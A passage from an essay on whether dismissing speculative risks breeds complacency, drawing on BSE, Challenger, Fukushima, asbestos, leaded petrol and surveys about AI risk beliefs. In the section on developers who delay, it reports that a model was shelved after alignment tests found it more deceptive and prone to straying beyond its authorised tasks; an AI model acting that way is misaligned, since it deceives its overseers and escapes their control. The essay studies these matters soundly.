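Two other differences affect how far the result applies to speculative technologies. The first suggests a weaker effect. Hannity's viewers could take easy precautions, such as washing their hands, so a change in belief could quickly change their behaviour. Someone who hears that self-replicating machines are impossible has no similar habit to give up. The second difference suggests a longer-lasting effect. As the epidemic spread, it became clear within weeks that the reassurance was false, but false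 reassurance about a technology that nobody will build for 20 years may go uncorrected for most of that time.

### Reassurance about British beef

The British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", is a closer parallel to a speculative technology risk. Veterinary scientists identified the disease in 1986. It spread because modern intensive farming used cattle feed that contained protein from the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it. Sheep had long had a similar disease, scrapie, with no sign that it harmed the people who ate them.

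In 1989, a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. In 2000, a public inquiry chaired by the judge Lord Phillips found that the warning was overlooked. For years, officials and ministers cited the working party's provisional opinion as if it were an established scientific finding, which turned a reasoned judgement that the risk was low into something much closer to a dismissal.

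In May 1990, after a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE ("mad cow disease"), Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras to reassure the public. The government's chief medical officer also said that people could eat beef safely. On 20 March 1996, ministers announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in ten young people. The new form eventually killed more than 170 people in Britain.

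The Phillips Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the announcement came in 1996, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

Loss of trust is a different harm from complacency, and the evidence that the public became complacent is mixed. Some people no doubt kept eating beef because ministers said it was safe. But others did not believe the ministers, and in 1990 some local authorities took beef off school menus. The inquiry could not estimate how much more beef people ate because of the reassurance, since it had no comparable population that had not been reassured.

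The effect on the people who had to carry out the precautions is clearer. In November 1989, the government banned cattle brain, spinal cord and certain other organs from human food. The ban was probably the public's most important protection, and it depended on slaughterhouse workers removing all of this tissue and on inspectors checking that they had. In 1995, government vets found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that inspectors had passed as fit to eat.

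The inquiry found that the precautions were carried out less rigorously because of the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten people. A slaughterhouse worker who had heard for years that beef was safe would have had little reason to treat a scrap of spinal cord as dangerous. But one reason the government gave for calling beef safe was that slaughterhouses were removing these tissues, so the reassurance helped to weaken a precaution it relied on.

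This finding is a judgement based on documents and testimony. Removing a whole spinal cord at speed is difficult, and some failures would have happened whatever the workers believed. Still, the case suggests that reassurance is most dangerous when it reaches people who must carry out a precaution. Ministers might have reduced this danger by saying that the risk to humans was probably small, but that the ban mattered because they might be wrong.

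### Beliefs about AI

Survey researchers can randomly assign messages to people, which they cannot do with television. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have used this method to study whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. Researchers have studied reassurance less, but one large experiment included favourable messages about AI and a group that read nothing.

In that experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy and help monitor the environment. Two others read that AI uses a lot of electricity and adds to carbon emissions. In each pair, one group's text was attributed to a scientist and the other's to a journalist.

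Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable messages raised the rating by about 21 points and the unfavourable ones lowered it by about 29. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. The unfavourable messages also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 11 points, but the favourable ones did not clearly raise them.

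So a short text can change a belief, at least for the few minutes until the next question. But this doesn't show that it makes people complacent. The favourable messages described benefits without telling anyone to ignore the costs, and AI's use of electricity is a present harm, not a speculative one. People who read either kind of message also rated themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment than people who read nothing. One would not expect that if reassurance works by making people overconfident, although feeling informed about a subject isn't the same as feeling safe.

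A much smaller survey asked about a more speculative risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls, of about 570 people in total, that the research group AI Impacts ran largely out of curiosity. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, then read an argument that AI was dangerous and estimated the chance again.

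When the argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. In the main poll, which had about 500 participants and left out the counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimate and 15 per cent lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

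These results are weak evidence that a brief counterargument can cancel the effect of a warning, because only 40 people saw the counterarguments and the comparison is between different polls. The main poll also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, and participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. Some of the changes in their estimates were therefore probably noise, and AI Impacts itself calls the poll "small and scrappy".

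Even a reliable result would not by itself show complacency, because a counterargument gives people a reason to think a risk is smaller. To test whether dismissal has its own effect, a survey would have to compare people who read the counterarguments with people who read only that the subject was not worth their time.

A reader of the AI Impacts page suggested following each counterargument with a reply. A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a similar format. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave a short talk, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that the same 89 audience members gave before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 per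 cent to about 70 per cent.

Confidence also rose after about an hour. People who had previously heard little about the subject gained the most, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. An equally fluent hour-long talk that played down the risk might make newcomers just as confident in a lower estimate, which would fit the complacency claim. Nobody tested this at Harvard. The audience there had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, and there was no comparison group.

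### Support for regulation

Someone who thinks a risk is small may still want rules, especially if the rules seem to impose little burden or the companies seem untrustworthy. Brodeur and colleagues asked their participants how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, again on a scale from −100 to 100. Participants who had read nothing averaged about 42, so most of them probably leaned towards regulation already.

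Brodeur and colleagues found that the favourable messages, taken together, reduced support for regulation by 4.2 points. A difference at least that large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if the messages had no effect, so the result misses the usual 5 per cent standard. The evidence is therefore weaker than their abstract suggests when it lists lower support among the messages' effects. The version attributed to a journalist reduced support by 6 points, which met the standard, but the effect of the version attributed to a scientist did not. The unfavourable messages increased support by 5.4 points, which also met the standard.

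All of these changes are small. The favourable messages moved beliefs by about 21 points and support for regulation by about 4, and the average participant who read them still favoured regulation. The messages had a larger effect on a question closer to their content. Support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by about 15 points after people read that such systems save energy.

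At Harvard, the share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Agreeing with a general statement like this requires no sacrifice, and neither study measured what people would give up for stricter rules, such as cheaper services or money for other public causes.

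### Willingness to act

None of these AI studies observed what people did afterwards, though Brodeur and colleagues did ask about intentions. After reading a favourable message, people were more inclined to choose an AI-enabled thermostat over a traditional one and more willing to pay for an AI chatbot, but they did not expect to use AI more in general. People who read an unfavourable message expected to use AI less, but were no less inclined to choose the thermostat. Buying such a thermostat is not careless, since it may well save energy, as the favourable message said.

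For extinction, the relevant behaviour would be political, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings about AI would lead people to do such things. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

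Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The method ranks messages against each other, so a theme can come last and still persuade many people. A high rank also doesn't show that a message would lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but seldom thought of this as a political matter. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

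Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand stricter rules for AI, suggest several reasons why extinction does badly as a message. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike any they have experienced. The message test did not check these explanations. But if they are right, they offer an alternative to the complacency claim, because people could fail to act on a remote danger even if nobody had told them to ignore it.

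Opinion polls are consistent with this. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several in which around 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when asked to name important problems, people placed AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Dismissing the risk might reduce stated concern but change little about what most people do, because so few of them were already doing anything about it.

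## Does dismissing a risk make developers and regulators complacent?

Developers and regulators can do much more about a speculative risk than the public can, since they decide how to design a machine, how thoroughly to test it and whether to let it run. Reassuring them may therefore do more damage than reassuring the public, as with the slaughterhouses in the BSE case. Engineering accidents leave memos, test results and testimony, so investigators can often trace how a reassuring judgement spread through an organisation.

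### Three routes to complacency

People may become complacent because a machine keeps working despite signs that something is wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this the "normalisation of deviance". A part behaves in a way its designers never intended, nothing terrible follows, and the people in charge come to regard the behaviour as normal, which makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

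An organisation may also declare an accident unthinkable. Nobody then writes a plan or asks for a budget to prepare for it, because doing so would imply that the accident could happen. If it does happen, the workers lack the training and equipment to deal with it.

Finally, a risk may fall into Price's reputation trap. His main example is cold fusion. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had achieved fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and the subject became disreputable. Price argues that critics could then cite the lack of respectable evidence as a reason not to look again. People could also assume that a dangerous technology was safe because there was no evidence of harm, even though nobody had studied it.

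### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint had failed in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from the rubber.

The danger was speculative at first. In 1977, four years before the shuttle first flew, engineers filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the joint opened when it should have closed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recounts that Thiokol doubted this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".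 A January 1978 memo warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and a second memo, to which the commission found no reply, made similar objections a year later.

In November 1981, the shuttle returned from its second flight with a burned O-ring. Gas had eroded the rubber to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch, although the designers had not expected it to touch the rings at all. Over the next few years, NASA and Thiokol calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, rather than treating any erosion as a failure of the design. In a laboratory test, a ring with 95 thousandths of an inch missing still sealed. An analysis put the worst possible erosion at 90 thousandths, and in March 1984 officials accepted the risk on that basis, with a margin of about 5 per cent.

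In April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, eroded by 171 thousandths of an inch and failed to seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on later launches, then waived it six times in a row.

Vaughan explains why these decisions made sense to people at the time. The shuttle was an experimental machine, and many of its parts performed unexpectedly on every mission, so an anomaly alone did not alarm engineers. They often saw less damage, or none, on the flight after a bad one, and concluded that they had fixed the problem. Once the damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the machine was performing as predicted.

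According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers" who broke the rules, but the original documents persuaded her that NASA had followed its own procedures consistently. NASA also stopped flying to repair faults it recognised as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. Its managers were willing to delay a launch for safety, but they no longer saw the O-rings as a reason to do so.

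### What 24 successful flights could show

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

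The engineers disagreed among themselves. Engineers at the manufacturer of the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, put the chance of engine failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer said 1 or 2 in 100. Management again said 1 in 100,000.

Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. A simple calculation shows how much reassurance this record could offer. If every flight has the same independent chance *p* of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴.

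| Chance of disaster on each flight | Chance of 24 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

A run of 24 successes was only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate as under the engineers', so it gave little reason to prefer management's lower figure. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The second loss was Columbia in 2003, after insulating foam struck its wing. Vaughan writes that NASA had similarly grown used to foam damage over many safe flights.

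Feynman thought NASA should have learned more from the burned O-rings than from the safe landings. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion on one flight was only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in an experiment. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack. Nobody fully understood what caused the O-ring erosion, so nobody could be sure it would go no deeper on the next flight.

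### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest previous launch was at 53°F (12°C), and soot had leaked past its O-rings. Thiokol's engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings and make them too slow to seal the joint as the motor ignited. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reproduces testimony about the teleconference that followed, in which the engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

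Past flights supported the engineers more strongly than they realised. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was drawn after the accident, but the pattern is clear. The managers missed it because they compared only the flights with damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed the whole record.

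When NASA staff asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, although he would not go against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, during which a senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Lund later testified that his company had always had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it had tried without success to prove they would fail.

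The managers spent hours considering the risk, so they did not quite dismiss it in the sense used here. Dismissal is easier to see in what reached the senior officials who made the final decision. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing included a warning that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The one-page version for the top-level review listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature. The readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight did not cover the O-ring problems at all. The officials in charge of the launch never heard about the teleconference, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

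Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". Officials at each level depended on the analysis from the level below, so nobody had to hide anything. When one group judged the damage acceptable, the next group took that as a reason not to look into it.

The Challenger accident is strong evidence that normalisation of deviance can happen, but weaker evidence about how often it leads to disaster. Investigators studied the O-rings so closely because those parts had failed. NASA was tolerating many other anomalies, and an engineer who demanded a halt for each of them would have been wrong most of the time.

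### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a huge earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Its backup generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of them. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had already calculated that such a wave was possible. In 2002, a government research body had concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. Using this assumption, TEPCO calculated in 2008 that the water at the plant could reach more than 15 metres above sea level. It had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the ground around four of the six reactors was only 10 metres high. The 2011 flood came close to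 the calculated height.

TEPCO decided that the estimate needed further study. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that the company took no "interim compensatory measures" and that the regulator did not require it to act promptly, as quoted in the International Business Times. Without building a sea wall, TEPCO could, for example, have put some backup equipment on higher ground while the study continued.

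Asking for more study is not the same as dismissing a risk. A company could reasonably have waited for better evidence before building an expensive sea wall, because the calculation relied on a disputed assumption about where great earthquakes could occur. But TEPCO's waiting was much harder to defend because it took no cheaper precautions in the meantime.

The belief that an accident was unthinkable shows more clearly in the emergency planning. In the foreword to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, wrote that people in Japan widely assumed their nuclear plants were so safe that an accident of this magnitude was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. Planners assumed that a plant would never lose all electrical power for more than a short time. They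 did not consider a crisis at several reactors at once, and prepared too little for a nuclear accident during a natural disaster. Workers at Fukushima therefore had to improvise in conditions they had not been trained for, often without suitable equipment.

These gaps are better evidence for the mechanism than the missing sea wall. A manager could doubt the tsunami estimate and still prepare for a long power failure, because something other than a tsunami could cause one. Failing to prepare makes sense only if the manager thinks a long power failure cannot happen or that somebody else has dealt with it.

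A 2012 inquiry by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade". It found that the country's Nuclear Safety Commission had told operators they did not need to consider a prolonged loss of all power because it was unlikely, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. The inquiry also concluded that regulators had been reluctant to create new rules because they had committed themselves to the idea that the plants were safe. A new rule would have suggested that their earlier assurances were wrong. This comes close to a direct finding that dismissing a risk led regulators to neglect it, but it is based on documents and testimony rather than a comparison with regulators who had given no assurances.

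### Profit as the rival explanation

A simpler explanation of both accidents is that caution would have cost money. The commission on Challenger concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". NASA made no profit, but Vaughan notes that keeping to schedule helped it secure annual funding from Congress. The Japanese parliamentary inquiry found that TEPCO had resisted new rules because they might interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

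In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode looked for a profit motive in the European Environment Agency's case studies, which include leaded petrol and asbestos. In virtually all the cases they reviewed, the industry expected to profit by carrying on.

This finding doesn't settle whether profit explains the neglect. Companies expect to profit from nearly everything they sell, including safe products, and the case studies consist mostly of warnings that people neglected. To test the explanation, researchers would have to compare these cases with warnings that companies heeded.

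Le Menestrel and Rode mention a few exceptions that provide part of that comparison. Inshore cod fishers in Newfoundland protested against overfishing by offshore fleets. Oyster growers in Arcachon, France, supported restrictions on a toxic boat paint, and beekeepers fought to have the evidence against an insecticide recognized. All three groups stood to lose money from the hazard itself, and they took the evidence seriously when other businesses with something to sell did not. Financial interest seems to affect which warnings people believe.

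But profit alone does not explain Fukushima, because the accident was ruinous for TEPCO. Even a company that cares only about money should buy a precaution if

*C* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the amount by which it reduces the probability of an accident, and *L* is what the accident would cost the company. If managers believe an accident is unthinkable, they will put *p* near zero and conclude that even a cheap precaution isn't worth buying. The law can also make *L* too small. Le Menestrel and Rode point out that society often bears most of the harm, and that a company can escape some of its liability through bankruptcy. Profit and dismissal can therefore work together.

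The cost of a precaution can also affect how likely the accident seems. Le Menestrel and Rode cite research on self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret an ambiguous situation in one's own favour. When caution is expensive, uncertainty in the evidence can become a welcome "excuse". Managers may then sincerely believe the risk is small, though they would have read the same evidence differently if the precaution had been free.

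Dismissing a risk can cause inaction if the people concerned believe the dismissal; otherwise it merely excuses inaction. According to Le Menestrel and Rode, Exxon publicly denied a climate problem that it had identified in private. The denial could not have reassured the company itself, but it could have reassured politicians and the public. At Manville, an asbestos company, managers apparently deceived themselves as well. A former president said that managers at every level had been "unwilling or unable to believe" in the long-term consequences of known hazards.

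The Challenger disaster shows how dismissing a risk can start as an excuse and become a cause of complacency. The engineers and managers who first called the O-ring damage acceptable had a schedule to keep and may have wanted to believe it. The senior officials who later read that the risk was acceptable had the same schedule, but also lacked the information that might have changed their minds.

### What AI experts know about the risks

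AI research offers a partial test of the reputation trap. If researchers had avoided studying catastrophic risk because it was disreputable, many would know little about it, and those who knew least might be the most dismissive. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers.

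Participants rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning in general, then rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks. Each person then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

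Many respondents did not know the safety concepts. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it, but his results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well.

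Respondents who knew more about AI safety were generally more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But the relationship was often weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers.

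Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement. The survey cannot establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The ten or so safety researchers knew the concepts well and were much less likely than the others to call the risks overstated, so they may also account for some of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Reading a warning did not clearly change anyone's views, but reading a brief text is not the same as knowing a field, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

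The survey answers give little sign of a reputation trap in 2025. Only 17 per cent of respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People who considered the subject disreputable may have ignored the survey email. But a simpler explanation for the lack of knowledge about AI safety is that most AI researchers specialise in something else, just as most programmers are not experts in computer security.

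Many did think the danger was remote. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and 42 per cent agreed that it was "too far away to be worth worrying about". At least 19 per cent must therefore have agreed with this and also said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Some of them may have been thinking of other catastrophes, and others may support the work in principle without feeling that it is urgent.

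### Forecasts that were too slow

The belief that AGI is too distant to worry about depends on a forecast, and recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too slow. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, were the furthest off, while AI experts did better but were still too slow. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

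Complacency is a poor explanation for underestimates of AI progress, because people who take the technology very seriously can underestimate it too. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but he predicted that AI would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

Todd's result weakens the case for delaying precautions on the ground that there is plenty of time. Faster progress doesn't prove that a particular harm is likely, though, because he scored forecasts of capability and revenue, not catastrophe. Company leaders, who had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, were slightly too optimistic, so as a group they did not underestimate how soon the technology they were building would become powerful.

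### Developers who delay

Commercial success does not always make developers complacent. Two of the leading AI companies held something back in 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

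On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

Anthropic's decision is the stronger counterexample to the claim that developers neglect speculative risks, because it acted on a harm that had not yet occurred, while OpenAI responded to something it had observed. But the effect of Anthropic's decision may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale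 research continued during the delay.

It is hard to tell how much warnings about the risks influenced these decisions. Both companies had talked about the dangers of advanced AI for years while building more powerful models, so voicing a risk does not stop a developer from going on. Delays can also serve a company's interests by protecting its reputation or avoiding a costly failure. A small precaution may also make a larger one less likely. Le Menestrel and Rode describe a "single action bias", in which people take one step against a danger and then feel they have done enough.

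Manville is an example of a company that changed after ignoring earlier warnings. In 1986, four years after asbestos claims had driven it into bankruptcy, it learned that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer. It voluntarily labelled the products as possibly carcinogenic, despite its lawyers' reluctance. Le Menestrel and Rode report that the company benefited from this policy, even though it took nearly five years to realise that the increase in cancer was too small to justify the label. However, a developer facing a purely speculative risk has no disaster of its own to learn from, as Manville did.

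Warnings seem more likely to change a developer's decision if someone turns them into a test beforehand. Researchers had worried about deceptive AI long before GPT-6.1 Astra, and by 2026 OpenAI could measure deception and compare the result with a standard. Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly had one evening to persuade his managers, without a number to give them. NASA's launch rules contained no minimum temperature for the O-rings. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below the 53°F limit if he had known about it.

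A standard helps only if the developer keeps to it. OpenAI sets its own requirements for releasing a model, and Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough. NASA had a formal constraint against launching until the O-ring problem was solved, but the manager who imposed it could also waive it.

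## What do historical cases of neglected warnings show?

Challenger and Fukushima were sudden accidents, but other technologies did their damage over decades, while people kept warning about them. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published the best-known collection of such histories, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in two volumes in 2001 and 2013.

### The Late Lessons project

The 2001 volume contains 14 case studies, on subjects including X-rays, overfishing and BSE. The editors picked well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. Each author had to answer four questions. When did the first credible scientific warning appear? What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, about it? What losses resulted, and who bore them? What can later decision-makers learn from it?

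The editors wanted authors to judge people by the knowledge of their time. Most of the authors had played some part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and the benzene chapter's author had spent years trying to reduce workers' exposure to benzene.

The second volume added 20 cases. Some were old, such as leaded petrol and mercury, while others were still in dispute, such as mobile phones and genetically modified crops. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee, who started the project, finds that governments acted as a precaution in only five of the 34 cases.

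The four histories below are ordered from the least speculative warning to the most. The account of antibiotic resistance covers more than the agency's, which focuses on the drugs farmers give to animals.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. A government doctor had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that officials ignored her report and two similar ones by other women inspectors, though nobody had refuted them.

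In 1899, a London doctor called Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who were in his workroom when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more care to keep workers from breathing the dust. The inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked whether the other nine workers had died. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textile factories.

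Others repeated Murray's reassurance for decades, because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time doctors can count the victims of one period, factories have usually become less dusty, and a manager can say that the figures reflect past conditions. It then takes another 20 to 40 years to find out whether the manager is right. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners who came back for the annual party, overlooking the colleagues who had died.

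British officials investigated asbestos in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action, but by 1918 American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The first proper health survey, published in Britain in 1930, examined 363 workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66 per cent of those with at least 20 years in the job. Britain introduced dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions between then and 1968.

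In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at an asbestos factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress his results. Five years later, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Of the 47 patients they studied, 45 had been exposed to asbestos, some of them as children playing on waste dumps.

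Asbestos also had real benefits. In 1967, *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it could possibly endanger. According to a 1919 estimate, asbestos insulation could have saved 95 per cent of the 2,216 people killed by fires in the world's theatres in the 1870s and 1880s. By the 1990s, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain alone. In 1999, Britain banned it completely, 101 years after Deane's report.

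Forecasts from the late 1990s put asbestos deaths in western Europe at 250,000 to 400,000 over the next 35 years. The World Health Organization now estimates that workplace exposure to asbestos kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected there between 1969 and 2030, and saved 41 billion of the expected 67 billion guilders in costs. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, and the figures depend on a forecast. But they suggest how long the damage lasts, since about 18,600 people would still have fallen ill after the earlier ban, presumably from dust they had breathed before it.

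The Dutch study starts in 1965 because by then most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. It therefore measures the cost of ignoring strong evidence rather than a speculative warning. But there was a speculative element too, because nobody in 1898 had predicted cancer. If governments had controlled the dust to prevent the lung injuries that Deane described, they would also have prevented many cancers.

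### Leaded petrol

Doctors had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous, but in the 1920s they did not know whether the small amounts in car exhaust would harm people in the street.

General Motors wanted to stop "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early in a powerful engine. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented it. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, point out that alcohol also prevented knocking. Midgley had praised alcohol blends to other engineers in 1921, but the blends were likely to be much less profitable.

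In 1922, chemistry professor Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data. He was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

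The workers who made tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, were the first people it harmed. In October 1924, five workers from a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within about a week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at other sites. The day after the fifth New Jersey death, the US Bureau of Mines published animal experiments that found no risk to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the additive's producer, the Ethyl Corporation, had the right to approve the drafts. Critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, said the researchers had used too few animals for too short a time.

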